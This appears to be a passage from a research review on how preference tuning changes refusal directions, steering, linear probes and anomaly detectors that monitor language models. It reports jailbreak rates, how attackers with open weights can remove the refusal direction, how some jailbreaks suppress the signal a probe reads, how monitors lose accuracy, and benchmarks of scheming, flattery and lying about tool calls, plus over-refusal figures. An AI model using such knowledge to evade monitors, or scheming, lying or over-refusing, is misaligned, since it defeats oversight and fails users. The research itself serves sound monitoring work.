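Nguyen and colleagues call refusal "concentrated" when a few parts of the network have most of the causal effect on it, which is different from a low stable rank. ORPO didn't make refusal more concentrated in this sense. In Llama, a single attention head had the largest effect after SFT, while after ORPO the effect was spread over several feed-forward blocks. In Gemma, the effect was spread fairly evenly after both SFT and ORPO.

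In most of their steering experiments, the researchers pushed models towards refusal, as a defender might. They measured how often jailbreak prompts succeeded and how well the models did on 200 MMLU questions. The table shows results without steering and at the highest steering strength. Where they tried two sets of layers, it shows results for the set where the refusal direction was strongest.

| Model | Training | Successful jailbreaks | MMLU accuracy |
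|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | SFT | 43.2% → 35.2% | 52.5% → 53.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | SFT with reasoning | 36.0% → 17.2% | 43.0% → 42.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | ORPO | 3.2% → 2.8% | 45.0% → 47.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | SFT | 32.8% → 5.6% | 59.0% → 30.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | SFT with reasoning | 32.4% → 30.8% | 64.5% → 59.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | ORPO | 16.4% → 7.6% | 49.5% → 34.0% |

No training method was consistently the easiest to steer. Reasoning-based SFT responded most to steering in Gemma and least in Qwen. ORPO left so few successful jailbreaks in Gemma that steering had little to improve. In Llama, steering at half the maximum strength reduced MMLU accuracy to between 0% and 4%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model had mostly stopped giving usable answers.

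Which layers were steered mattered as much as how the model was trained. At the layers with the largest causal effect on refusal, steering the ORPO version of Qwen cut successful jailbreaks from 18.8% to 8.4% with almost no loss on MMLU. All these figures come from single runs.

Nguyen and colleagues interpret their results as a trade-off among three properties: refusal that does not depend on a few components, steering towards safety that does not damage other abilities, and mistakes that can be corrected with small local changes. None of the training methods achieved all three.

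The results show that none of these nine models was ideal, but they are weaker evidence of a general trade-off. One objection to reasoning-based SFT is that it makes answers longer and more expensive, but neither length nor expense is among the three properties. ORPO is faulted for refusing too many harmless requests, but SFT refused more of them in every model family, including 59.6% compared with 34.4% in Llama. Steering the ORPO version of Gemma also left its MMLU score intact. The training data weren't fully matched either, because SFT used 20,000 examples and ORPO used 11,179 prompts with paired answers.

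### Whether concentration also helps defenders

Steering along a single refusal direction is a simple way for defenders to make a model more cautious, but it doesn't make the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In experiments by Joad and colleagues, refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, so the share of prompts that the models handled correctly stayed near 50%.

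Steering in the other direction can reduce mistaken refusals, but it can also let more jailbreaks succeed, by an amount that varies between models. When Nguyen and colleagues steered the ORPO version of Gemma this way, refusals of harmless prompts fell from 31.6% to 20.4%, while successful jailbreaks rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. In the SFT version of Qwen, mistaken refusals fell from 63.6% to 44.0%, but successful jailbreaks rose from 31.2% to 39.6%.

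Preference tuning may be a better defence than steering when the available safety data cover only a narrow area. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) compares DPO, a form of preference tuning, with several forms of steering. DPO's benefits carried over best from one domain to safety in general, while two common steering methods transferred poorly and sometimes made general safety worse. But DPO also lost the most protection after later fine-tuning on harmless data, with the attack success rate rising by 0.271 on average across two kinds of attack.

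Concentration has a clearer advantage for monitoring, at least in principle. In the earlier example of three equally long, perpendicular signals for drugs, fraud and hacking, a linear probe pointing along their average picks up 1/√3, or about 58%, of each signal's length. If the three signals point the same way, the probe picks up their full length. A developer could also pick up the full length of the perpendicular signals by running a separate probe for each, which would add little computation. Concentration would help more with a kind of danger missing from the probe's training examples, because the existing probe would detect it if it produced the same signal.

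Whether a concentrated refusal signal helps the developer or an attacker depends on who has the weights. If a developer hosts the model and keeps its weights secure, the signal can help the developer's probes without letting users steer the model. If the weights are public, an attacker can remove the refusal direction and run the model without any probe.

The refusal direction may be an unreliable monitor even when a developer's weights are secure. Arditi and colleagues found that some jailbreak prompts work by suppressing the signal along this direction, so a probe that reads it could miss successful attacks. A probe for harmfulness may do better, since models seem to represent a request's harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse it.

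A more concentrated refusal signal also doesn't necessarily make harmful requests stand out more. When Abbas and colleagues plotted activations in two dimensions, harmful and harmless prompts overlapped more after latent adversarial training, even though the differences between them had become more concentrated. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), DPO and ORPO often made preference-related features harder for linear probes to separate.

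## Whether linear probes lose accuracy

Refitting a probe can recover a signal that tuning has moved, but not one that tuning has weakened. Fitting new probes to the tuned model is therefore the better way to test the premise that narrow activations contain less signal for probes to detect. Most experiments so far have tested probes fitted before the tuning.

Probes fitted to base models have mostly kept their accuracy on the chat and reasoning models built from them, and new probes have often done slightly better. The main evidence of a loss comes from two small models in which DPO made it harder for a new probe to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. Fine-tuning on refusals has also made some old probes unreliable.

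### When compression helps and when it hurts

A probe gives each activation x the score w·x. How well it separates two classes depends on the gap between their average scores, relative to how much the scores vary within each class:

d′ = w · (μ₁ − μ₀) / s

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and s is the standard deviation of the scores within a class. If the scores in both classes are normally distributed with the same s, the AUC is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

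Compression helps the probe if it shrinks the spread by a larger factor than the gap, and hurts it if the reverse is true.

| Effect of tuning | Gap | Spread | d′ | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.92 |
| Both halve | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.92 |
| Gap falls by a fifth, spread halves | 1.6 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.99 |
| Gap halves, spread falls by a fifth | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.81 |

A new probe can also change its weights. Let λᵢ be the variance within a class along its i-th principal direction, and gᵢ the gap between the class averages along that direction. The best linear probe then achieves

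d′² = g₁²/λ₁ + g₂²/λ₂ + … + g_d²/λ_d

A gap of 0.1 along a direction with variance 0.01 contributes as much as a gap of 1 along a direction with variance 1. If tuning shrinks one of these directions equally for all prompts, the squared gap gᵢ² and the variance λᵢ fall by the same factor and the sum stays the same, so a lower effective rank needn't make the best new probe worse. In practice, though, developers often fit probes on a few hundred examples with a penalty on large weights, and both the small sample and the penalty make a low-variance direction harder to use.

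An old probe can also miss more harmful prompts after tuning even when its AUC is unchanged, because its alarm threshold no longer suits the new scores. Suppose harmless prompts score 0 on average and harmful ones score 2, with a standard deviation of 1 and an alarm threshold of 1. The probe catches 84% of harmful prompts and raises a false alarm on 16% of harmless ones. If tuning halves every score, the AUC stays at 0.92, but the old threshold catches only 50% of harmful prompts.

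### Base-model probes on chat and reasoning models

In each of four model families, Tsatsos fitted a probe to the base model and applied it unchanged to the developer's chat model and to a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. He used XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that deliberately contain alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" The probe's input was the average activation over the last eight tokens of each prompt. He scored it only on types of prompt that he had left out of its training data.

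| Base model | AUC on the base model | On the distilled model | On the chat model | Rotation (distilled, chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.872 | 34.9°, 33.6° |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.925 | 35.1°, 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.926 | 31.2°, 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.938 | 30.5°, 17.1° |

The probes' AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027. On a second set of prompts from OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse too much, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053. Small losses remain possible, since the uncertainty range for one distilled model extends to a loss of 0.045. The uncertainty ranges are also too narrow, because the test rounds share most of their training data.

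The last column shows how far the safety direction, the average unsafe activation minus the average safe one, had rotated from its direction in the base model. If both classes form round clouds of equal size and the probe points along the old safety direction, a rotation of θ multiplies the gap between the classes' average scores by cos θ and leaves the spread of the scores unchanged. The old probe should then keep 82% of the separation at 35° and 96% at 17°.

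On the distilled models, the old probes kept between 88% and 98% of the separation that newly fitted probes achieved, which was more than the cosine predicted in all four families. For example, on the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a new probe had an AUC of 0.881 and the old probe had an AUC of 0.875. The rotation implied an AUC of about 0.83 for the old probe. On the chat models, two old probes kept more separation than the cosine predicted and two kept less.

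Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation lies in directions that don't affect the probe's output, which is possible because a fitted probe doesn't point exactly along the safety direction. The comparison may also overstate the share of the signal that old probes keep, because a new probe fitted on at most 450 prompts, with thousands of entries in each activation, probably misses some of the available signal.

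The rotation doesn't seem to be specific to safety. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How" or is longer than the median, and distillation rotated them by similar amounts. Even if probes did no better than the cosine formula predicts, a 35° rotation would lower the AUC for the distilled Llama model only from 0.930 to about 0.89.

The distilled models had undergone SFT but no preference tuning. Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B had undergone both SFT and RLHF, and its AUC rose. The experiment can't separate the effects of the two stages, but RLHF could have caused a large loss only if SFT produced a gain large enough to offset it. In a preliminary run with models trained by reinforcement learning alone, whose activations had barely changed, the AUC changed by at most 0.002.

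### How much of the signal is in the words

A probe that mostly detects alarming words rather than harmfulness will probably transfer well to any successor model that still represents those words, however its representations of more abstract concepts have changed. To test for this, Tsatsos trained classifiers on the text of the prompts alone. The best one, which counted sequences of three to five characters, scored 0.728 on XSTest, compared with 0.878 to 0.931 for the base-model probes.

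The advantage was smaller on OR-Bench, where the task was to separate toxic prompts from harmless ones that sound dangerous. The text classifier scored 0.640, and the probes scored 0.747, 0.669, 0.702 and 0.840, in the order of the table. For Llama, the uncertainty ranges of the probe and the text classifier overlap. Tsatsos also cites a 2026 study by Cheng Wang and colleagues in which word counts detected malicious prompts as well as probes did. In that study, both methods failed on new kinds of data.

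The choice of threshold caused more problems than the change of model. At their default threshold, the base-model probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68%, although their AUC had changed little. At a threshold that flagged 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, the probes flagged only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. A developer who reuses a probe should therefore expect to reset its threshold even when its AUC barely changes.

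### Old probes that failed

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) report much larger losses on XSTest. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on only 256 or 512 refusal examples. The AUC of probes trained before the fine-tuning fell by 0.080 to 0.098 on the smaller model and by 0.048 to 0.081 on the larger one. Storing the weights at lower precision, without any further training, lowered the AUC of the smaller model's probes by up to 0.036.

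Differences between the two studies may explain why fine-tuning on a few hundred examples reduced probe accuracy more than distillation on 800,000. Bakker and Louizos averaged the results over six layers from early to late, while Tsatsos used the training data to choose the best layer, so a probe in a weak layer would lower only the first study's reported accuracy. The fine-tuning examples also targeted refusal, which is closely tied to the distinction in XSTest. Neither study tests which of these differences matters.

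*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) gives mixed support to the idea that training on a topic damages the probes for that topic. Privacy fine-tuning did the most damage to probes for private information, but safety fine-tuning left refusal probes comparatively stable. New probes fitted to the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so the signal had mostly moved rather than disappeared.

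Bakker and Louizos also tried to keep old probes accurate for longer. They described each activation by its angles to a fixed set of several hundred reference activations, called anchors, and fitted the probe to the angles instead of the raw numbers. Combining several layers in this way reduced the losses to between 0.033 and 0.042 on the smaller model and to 0.012 or less on the larger one. The same method can move a probe between unrelated models, even if their raw activations have different numbers of entries.

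Probes can lose accuracy even when the model's weights stay the same. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) froze the weights of Gemma 2 2B and changed only the material that came with each prompt. Their probes, which predicted the kinds of toxicity in online comments, scored between 0.77 and 0.83 with the original instructions, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With optimised instructions or learned prefixes, the same probes scored between 0.16 and 0.73. Retraining the probes restored the scores to between 0.74 and 0.80.

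Padding the prompt to the same length with filler also made the old probes worse. A developer who fits a probe on plain text and then runs it on a chat model with a system prompt and chat template could therefore see it fail and wrongly blame preference tuning. Tsatsos avoided this by giving every model in a family the same tokens, although that meant testing the chat models outside their usual format.

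### Truthfulness and refusal

Whether a probe trained on the base model stays accurate after post-training may depend on what it detects. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared truthfulness and refusal in the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and in a version that the Tülu 3 project trained from the same base with SFT only.

For truthfulness, they used statements about simple facts, such as which country a city is in. They computed the difference between the average activations on true and false statements from five datasets, then used it as a probe on a sixth. The table shows the average accuracy over six choices of test dataset.

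| Model tested | Its own probe | The base model's probe |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| SFT | 90.6% | 91.3% |
| Instruct | 92.7% | 93.2% |

The base model's probe was slightly more accurate on both tuned models than their own probes were, and more accurate than it had been on the base model. On any single dataset, it fell short of the tuned model's own probe by at most 2.3 percentage points. The base model's truthfulness direction also switched the tuned models' answers between "true" and "false" about as well as their own directions did. The test statements are short and unambiguous, so these results may not extend to deception or to subtle errors in long answers.

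Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction in each model from harmful and harmless requests. The base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity with the other two. They then removed each direction while the models responded to harmful requests, and added it while the models responded to harmless ones. The table shows how often the models refused.

| Test | Model | Unsteered | Own direction | Base model's direction |
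|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed, harmful requests | SFT | 99% | 79% | 99% |
| Removed, harmful requests | Instruct | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| Added, harmless requests | SFT | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Added, harmless requests | Instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% |

Du and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction transfers only to a limited extent from base to tuned models. The base model's direction clearly failed to transfer to the Instruct model, but it did make the SFT model refuse most harmless requests. Transfer from tuned to base models works better. Du and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kissane and colleagues, which found that a chat model's refusal direction also controls refusal in its base model.

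This asymmetry may partly reflect a poor estimate of the base model's refusal direction. The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, and adding its own direction made it refuse only 59% of harmless ones. A direction computed from a model that rarely refuses could easily differ from the one that matters for refusal after tuning.

The refusal result also seems to conflict with Tsatsos's, but the two studies may have measured different things. Both took the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts in the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Tsatsos found that this direction rotated by only 24° between the two versions, a cosine of about 0.91, while Du and colleagues found almost no similarity. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of matched prompts and rescaled every coordinate, whereas Du and colleagues chose the layer and token position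 where the direction steered best. Du and colleagues' direction is therefore more likely to reflect the decision to refuse, and Tsatsos's the content of the request.

Du and colleagues didn't test the refusal directions as probes, so their experiment doesn't show that a base-model probe for harmful requests would fail on a tuned model.

They also traced where the Llama and Mistral models store facts. For each layer and token, they replaced an activation from a false statement with the matching activation from a true one, and measured how far the answer moved towards "true". The resulting maps for base and tuned Llama models correlated at about 0.98 or higher. Activations from the base model nearly always worked in the tuned model, but the reverse often failed, which suggests that post-training adds new ways of representing facts while leaving the old ones usable.

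A base-model probe is like the base model's later layers in that reverse test, because both were fitted to the base model and both receive the tuned model's activations. The truthfulness probes still worked, possibly because a probe needs only one direction to be preserved, while later layers may depend on many.

### Refused answers and feature dictionaries

Preference tuning may leave information readable in a model's activations even when the model refuses to state it. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) used jailbreak prompts to get figures from three chat models (two Gemma 2 models and Yi 6B). Chat models often decline to give these figures, such as the average IQ of a country or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. The researchers then tried to predict each model's answer, whether or not it was accurate, from that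 model's activation on a harmless sentence that only named the country or occupation.

For Gemma 2 9B, the probes' predictions for most questions about occupations correlated at around 0.7 with the jailbroken answers, and some correlations exceeded 0.9. The correlations were significantly lower for the smaller Gemma model and Yi 6B. Shrivastava and Holtzman then fitted probes to the base models' activations and answers, and applied them to the chat models. These probes did about as well as the chat models' own on many questions, but clearly worse on some, especially those about political figures and invented names.

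These failures don't necessarily mean that tuning moved or removed the information. The old probe learned to predict the base model's answers, but the researchers scored it against the chat model's. If the two models gave different answers, the probe would look worse even if the activations hadn't changed. In many of the failed cases, a probe trained on the chat model also did badly, so there may have been little to transfer.

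Researchers can test the same question for thousands of features at once with sparse autoencoders. Each autoencoder learns a set of features, called a dictionary, and researchers can check whether a base model's dictionary still describes the activations of its chat model. Tsatsos cites another study by Kissane and colleagues, from 2024, which replaced a layer's activations with a dictionary's reconstruction and measured how much of its ability to predict text the model kept. In Mistral 7B's chat model, the base dictionary preserved 98.85% of that ability, compared with 99.01% for a dictionary trained on the chat model. But in the first version of Gemma 2B, the base dictionary reconstructed the chat activations poorly.

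A 2026 study by Galichin and colleagues suggests that features remain relevant in chat models but become active in different patterns. Dictionaries trained on the base models reconstructed the chat activations of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models 7% to 8% less well than the base activations. A probe built on one such feature might keep its meaning but need a new threshold.

### New probes after preference tuning

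Tsatsos also fitted new probes to the tuned models. On XSTest, all eight scored higher than the probes fitted to and tested on their base models, by 0.003 to 0.026 for the distilled models and by 0.016 to 0.052 for the chat models. On OR-Bench, six of the eight scored higher. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC rose from 0.908 in the base model to 0.948 in the chat model, which corresponds to about 22% more separation between the classes. If post-training narrowed that model's activations, it narrowed the spread within each class more than the gap between the classes.

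The most direct test of preference tuning comes from Sinha, Garg and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*. They applied six methods to SmolLM3 3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B. Besides DPO, PPO and ORPO, they used three that are new here:

- SimPO, a relative of DPO that doesn't need a frozen copy of the model
- KTO, which learns from single answers labelled good or bad
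- GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each sampled answer's reward with the average for its group

For each pair of answers, they subtracted the activation on the rejected answer from the activation on the preferred one. They trained the probe to distinguish this difference from its negative. The table shows the AUC of a new probe at the best layer of each model.

| Training | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B |
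|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.851 | 0.906 | 0.938 |
| KTO | 0.971 | 0.980 | 0.988 |
| GRPO | 0.904 | 0.959 | 0.967 |
| PPO | 0.852 | 0.907 | 0.938 |
| SimPO | 0.852 | 0.907 | 0.938 |
| DPO | 0.853 | 0.876 | 0.908 |
| ORPO | 0.855 | 0.860 | 0.912 |

DPO and ORPO made preferences harder for new probes to read in Llama and Qwen, but not in SmolLM3. DPO reduced the separation by about 12% in Llama and 14% in Qwen. PPO and SimPO changed almost nothing, while KTO and GRPO produced large gains. Preference tuning therefore has no single effect on new probes.

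The gains are harder to trust than the losses. Sinha and colleagues trained the methods on different versions of the same dataset, and apparently took each probe's examples from the matching version. KTO's version labels answers individually, so the pairs built from it may have been easier to tell apart. KTO also hardly changed the models' scores on MT-Bench, a chat test graded by another language model. Llama's score went from 6.33 to 6.31. A large change in the probe's score with so little change in behaviour is at least a reason to repeat the test on identical data. The difference in data explains GRPO's gains less well, because PPO used the same version as GRPO and its probe scores didn't rise.

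The drop in probe scores after ORPO may reflect general damage to the models. ORPO's learning rate was ten times that of DPO, and MT-Bench scores fell from 6.33 to 2.12 for Llama and from 7.35 to 5.41 for Qwen. General damage can't explain the drop in probe scores after DPO, since both models scored slightly higher on MT-Bench after DPO. The dataset doesn't explain it either, because SimPO used the same version and didn't change the probe scores.

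The scores may have stayed the same under PPO and SimPO because those runs barely altered the models. In Llama, the length of the probe's weight vector also stayed almost the same, at 24.86 before training, 24.77 after PPO and 24.75 after SimPO. All the methods trained only small low-rank additions to the attention layers, in models that their developers had already tuned to follow instructions. Preference tuning all the weights of a model that had only been through SFT could change the scores more, in either direction.

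Sinha and colleagues attribute the drop in probe accuracy after DPO to a rotation of the features that carry preferences. But rotation alone can't lower the accuracy of a newly trained probe, because its weights can rotate to match. The gap between the classes must also have shrunk relative to their spread, or the signal must have become less linear.

Sinha and colleagues didn't measure effective rank, so the probes' loss of accuracy can't be attributed to narrower activations. Li and colleagues saw effective rank rise during DPO in Tülu 3.1. If the same happened here, the probes lost accuracy while the activations spread out, which is the opposite of what the premise predicts. Sinha and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of tuned models less accurately, and interpret this as a sign that the activations used more dimensions. But after DPO, the share of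 variance that the autoencoders captured fell only in Llama, from 0.933 to 0.917, and rose in Qwen, from 0.941 to 0.969. The measurements before and after training also come from different layers.

It is also unclear which activations the probes used. According to the main text, they come from the last token of each answer, but according to an appendix, they come from the last token of the prompt. At that point the model hasn't read either answer, so the two activations would be identical and their difference would be zero. The main text is probably right, which would mean that the probes read completed answers.

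These results have limited implications for monitoring because the probes judged which of two answers people would prefer, whereas a misuse monitor judges whether a single request or answer is dangerous. DPO could make the first distinction harder for a probe to detect without affecting the second.

### DPO and toxicity

Earlier work suggests why DPO might change behaviour without removing the features a monitor detects. According to Du and colleagues, a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues found that DPO left the vectors that promote toxic text in place. The model instead learned many small offsets, spread across the network, that steered its activations around those vectors. Sinha and colleagues add that toxic features became harder to read in early layers and shifted to later ones. A toxicity probe fixed to an early layer could therefore lose accuracy after DPO even though a probe at a later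 layer would still work.

In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang and colleagues extended this work to other preferences. They switched off one component of a model at a time and measured whether the preferred behaviour became more or less likely. Some components promoted the behaviour and others suppressed it, often on the same input. DPO substantially rearranged these effects and could weaken the suppression, but it didn't reliably eliminate it.

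All of these changes are side effects of DPO. Training a model against a monitor's score is a different and stronger pressure. Even so, in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), new probes separated harmful from benign examples nearly as well after this training as in the base model.

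## Whether anomaly detectors lose sensitivity

Nobody appears to have tested an anomaly detector on the same model just before and after preference tuning. The closest experiments compare base models with chat models, or with models fine-tuned on labelled examples. Detectors refitted after this training were slightly less accurate in some cases and much more accurate in others. One detector that still used the base model's activations to define what was normal did little better than guessing.

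### Distance in units of normal spread

The usual anomaly score for activations is the Mahalanobis distance. If normal activations have mean μ and covariance Σ, the squared distance of a new activation x is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) = g₁²/λ₁ + g₂²/λ₂ + … + g_d²/λ_d

Here gᵢ is the displacement of x from the mean along the i-th principal direction, and λᵢ is the variance of normal activations along that direction. The formula therefore measures each displacement in units of the normal spread.

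Suppose an anomaly lies 2 units from the mean along a direction where normal activations have a standard deviation of 1, so its distance D is 2. The table shows how tuning could change this distance for a detector refitted to the tuned model and for a stale one that keeps the old mean and spread.

| Effect of tuning | Displacement | Normal spread | Distance, refitted | Distance, stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
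| None | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Spread halves | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Both halve | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Displacement halves | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If normal activations follow a bell curve, an alarm threshold of 2.6 standard deviations from the mean flags about 1% of normal inputs. The anomaly exceeds this threshold only if the spread of normal activations halves, the anomaly stays the same distance from the mean, and developers refit the detector. Compression can therefore make a detector more sensitive, make it less sensitive, or leave its sensitivity unchanged.

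Like a newly fitted probe, a refitted detector in principle loses no sensitivity when effective rank falls, provided that tuning makes the same invertible linear change to normal and abnormal activations. This does not hold for a stale detector. If tuning moves every activation by 3 along the direction in the example, the average normal input has a distance of 3 and sets off the alarm.

Unlike a probe, the detector has no labels showing which directions matter, so it adds up the variation along all of them. With 4,096 directions, normal inputs have an average D² of 4,096 and, for bell-shaped data, a standard deviation of about 90. The anomaly in the example adds only 4 to D², or 16 if the spread halves, so an anomaly must be much larger or show up along many directions to be detected.

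Harmful requests can differ enough from ordinary ones for an anomaly detector to identify them. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a detector fitted only to requests for help. In a 52-billion-parameter model, a variant of the Mahalanobis distance separated these requests from harmful ones with an AUC of about 0.85. Adding ten harmful examples raised the AUC to 0.94.

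Other detectors use the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network that typically compresses its input and then rebuilds it. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) trains one only on representations of safe inputs and flags any input whose representation the autoencoder rebuilds poorly. If normal activations all lay in a flat plane, the best linear autoencoder would rebuild them perfectly and give any other activation an error equal to its distance from the plane. If normal activations spanned fewer dimensions, an anomaly could stand out in more directions, but tuning could also push the anomaly into the plane and hide it.

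### Directions with almost no variance

The Mahalanobis distance is very sensitive to shifts along directions in which normal activations barely vary. If the standard deviation along one direction is 0.01, a shift of 0.05 adds 25 to the squared distance, as much as a shift of 5 along a direction with a standard deviation of 1. A harmless change in language or formatting could therefore set off an alarm by shifting activations slightly along such a direction.

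In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) combined a Mahalanobis detector with a guard model, a classifier that labels conversations as safe or unsafe. The combination flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations, but 98.4% of safe conversations translated into Swahili. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the detector's normal data cut the Swahili figure to 7.6% without lowering the average detection rate for harmful behaviour. The original data probably varied little along the directions that represent language, and the new examples raised that variance.

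Small samples also make the estimate unstable. With 200 normal prompts and 4,096 entries per activation, at least 3,897 directions have an estimated variance of zero, so Σ has no inverse. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) gave a detector one example of each normal category. The Mahalanobis distance did no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.5, while the simpler cosine distance scored between 0.905 and 0.991.

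A detector can misjudge normal inputs even when it is fitted on more examples than there are directions. For bell-shaped data with 1,000 entries per activation and 2,000 normal examples, new normal inputs have about twice the average D² of the examples used for fitting. A threshold set on the fitting examples would therefore flag nearly all new normal inputs. This error doesn't depend on the size of the variances, so narrowing doesn't cause it. Developers need separate normal data to set the threshold.

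To handle near-zero variances, developers commonly add a small constant, say 0.01, to every variance before inverting Σ. This does make the detector less sensitive when tuning narrows the activations. With the constant, the anomaly with displacement 2 and normal spread 1 has a distance of 1.99. If tuning shrinks both by a factor of 100, the distance falls to 0.20, because the constant is now much larger than the normal variance. Without the constant, the distance would have stayed at 2.

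### Refitted detectors after fine-tuning

Early studies tested whether a model's activations could be used to detect text from outside a chosen dataset, a task called out-of-distribution detection. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) compared pretrained RoBERTa, a small language model, with versions fine-tuned to classify texts. Liu, Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B to write the name of a text's category. The table gives the AUC of Mahalanobis detectors fitted separately to each version.

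| Model | Normal texts | Unfamiliar texts | Pretrained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Newsgroup posts | A logical-inference dataset | 1.000 | 0.945 |
| RoBERTa | Some news categories | Other news categories | 0.550 | 0.877 |
| LLaMA 7B | Newsgroup posts | Several other datasets | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| LLaMA 7B | Some banking requests | Other banking requests | 0.896 | 0.958 |
| LLaMA 7B | Some travel requests | Other travel requests | 0.895 | 0.980 |

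Fine-tuning RoBERTa helped its detector spot unfamiliar categories from the same dataset, but made it worse at spotting texts from a different dataset. At a threshold that accepted 95% of newsgroup posts, the detector accepted none of the inference texts before fine-tuning and 24.8% after the fine-tuning method that performed best on this test.

This loss came as normal activations spread out rather than narrowed. In the pretrained RoBERTa, the centres of the newsgroup topics were 1.5° apart on average. One pass of fine-tuning moved them about 91° apart, and the average angle between a post and its own topic's centre grew from 4.3° to 19.6°. Texts from other datasets then fell between topics, where Uppaal and colleagues found them harder to detect. LLaMA's detector barely got worse. Liu, Zhan and colleagues found that training the model to write category names preserved detection better than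 attaching a separate classifier.

Feng and colleagues tested failures closer to the ones developers worry about. They trained a Gemma 2 9B guard on data that excluded seven kinds of misbehaviour, including scheming, extreme flattery and lying about failed tool calls. They then fitted Mahalanobis detectors to the pretrained model's or the guard's activations on safe training conversations, and added each detector's score to the guard's.

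At a false-alarm rate of 1% on familiar safe conversations, the guard alone caught 38.8% of the excluded failures on average. Adding a detector based on the pretrained model's last-token activations raised this to 39.4%, and adding one based on the guard's own last-token activations raised it to 44.8%. When the detectors used activations averaged over all tokens instead, both combinations caught 39.3%. Fine-tuning may therefore have helped mainly by training the last token's activation to separate safe conversations from unsafe ones.

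The guards' activations also suggest how training could hide anomalies. In a guard based on Qwen2.5-32B, familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe, and some unfamiliar failures lay along the same line. Feng and colleagues suggest that the guard had lost distinctions that weren't useful in its training. That would leave anomalies closer to familiar activations. But the pretrained Gemma model, which hadn't been through this training, still gave the less useful detector, possibly because its activations contained more irrelevant variation.

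They also conclude that the detector helps most with failures far from the line, but this is true only of relative gains. The Qwen guard's detection rate rose from 0% to 3.2% for insecure code, one of those distant failures, and from 32.0% to 54.2% for jailbreaks.

### Base and chat versions of the same model

*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) is the closest published test of the premise. Llorente-Saguer fitted the same kind of detector separately to the base and chat versions of two small Qwen models, using 200 safe prompts each time. The detector finds the direction along which the safe activations vary most and measures the angle between that direction and each new activation. It flags activations whose angle is much larger or smaller than the safe average.

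The test compared 520 harmful prompts from the AdvBench dataset with 520 new safe ones. The table gives the spread of the angles for safe prompts and the gap between the average angles for safe and harmful prompts, both in radians.

| Model | Normal spread | Displacement | Displacement ÷ spread | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, base | 0.272 | 0.650 | 2.39 | 0.964 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, chat | 0.267 | 0.623 | 2.33 | 0.950 |
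| Qwen2.5-0.5B, base | 0.188 | 0.462 | 2.46 | 0.959 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, chat | 0.183 | 0.448 | 2.45 | 0.942 |

Spread and displacement both shrank by 2% to 4%, similar to the case in the worked example where they fall together. The AUC fell by about 0.015. Using several directions instead of one lowered it by 0.033 to 0.063, so the choice of detector affected the AUC more than the model's post-training did.

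Llorente-Saguer also tested versions of the chat models without their refusal direction. The detector's AUC was 0.952 on the larger model and 0.937 on the smaller, close to its scores on the intact chat models, so it didn't depend on the models' ability to refuse.

These results may not apply to more varied attacks. The harmful prompts had an angular spread of only 0.03 to 0.05 radians, which Llorente-Saguer thinks is most likely because AdvBench prompts share a narrow sentence pattern. The detector also separated them perfectly from XSTest's safe but alarming prompts in every model, but this could reflect wording as much as harmfulness. He chose the best layer using the harmful test prompts, although most layers gave similar results. The chat models also went through post-training other than preference tuning, so the small loss can't be attributed to preference tuning.

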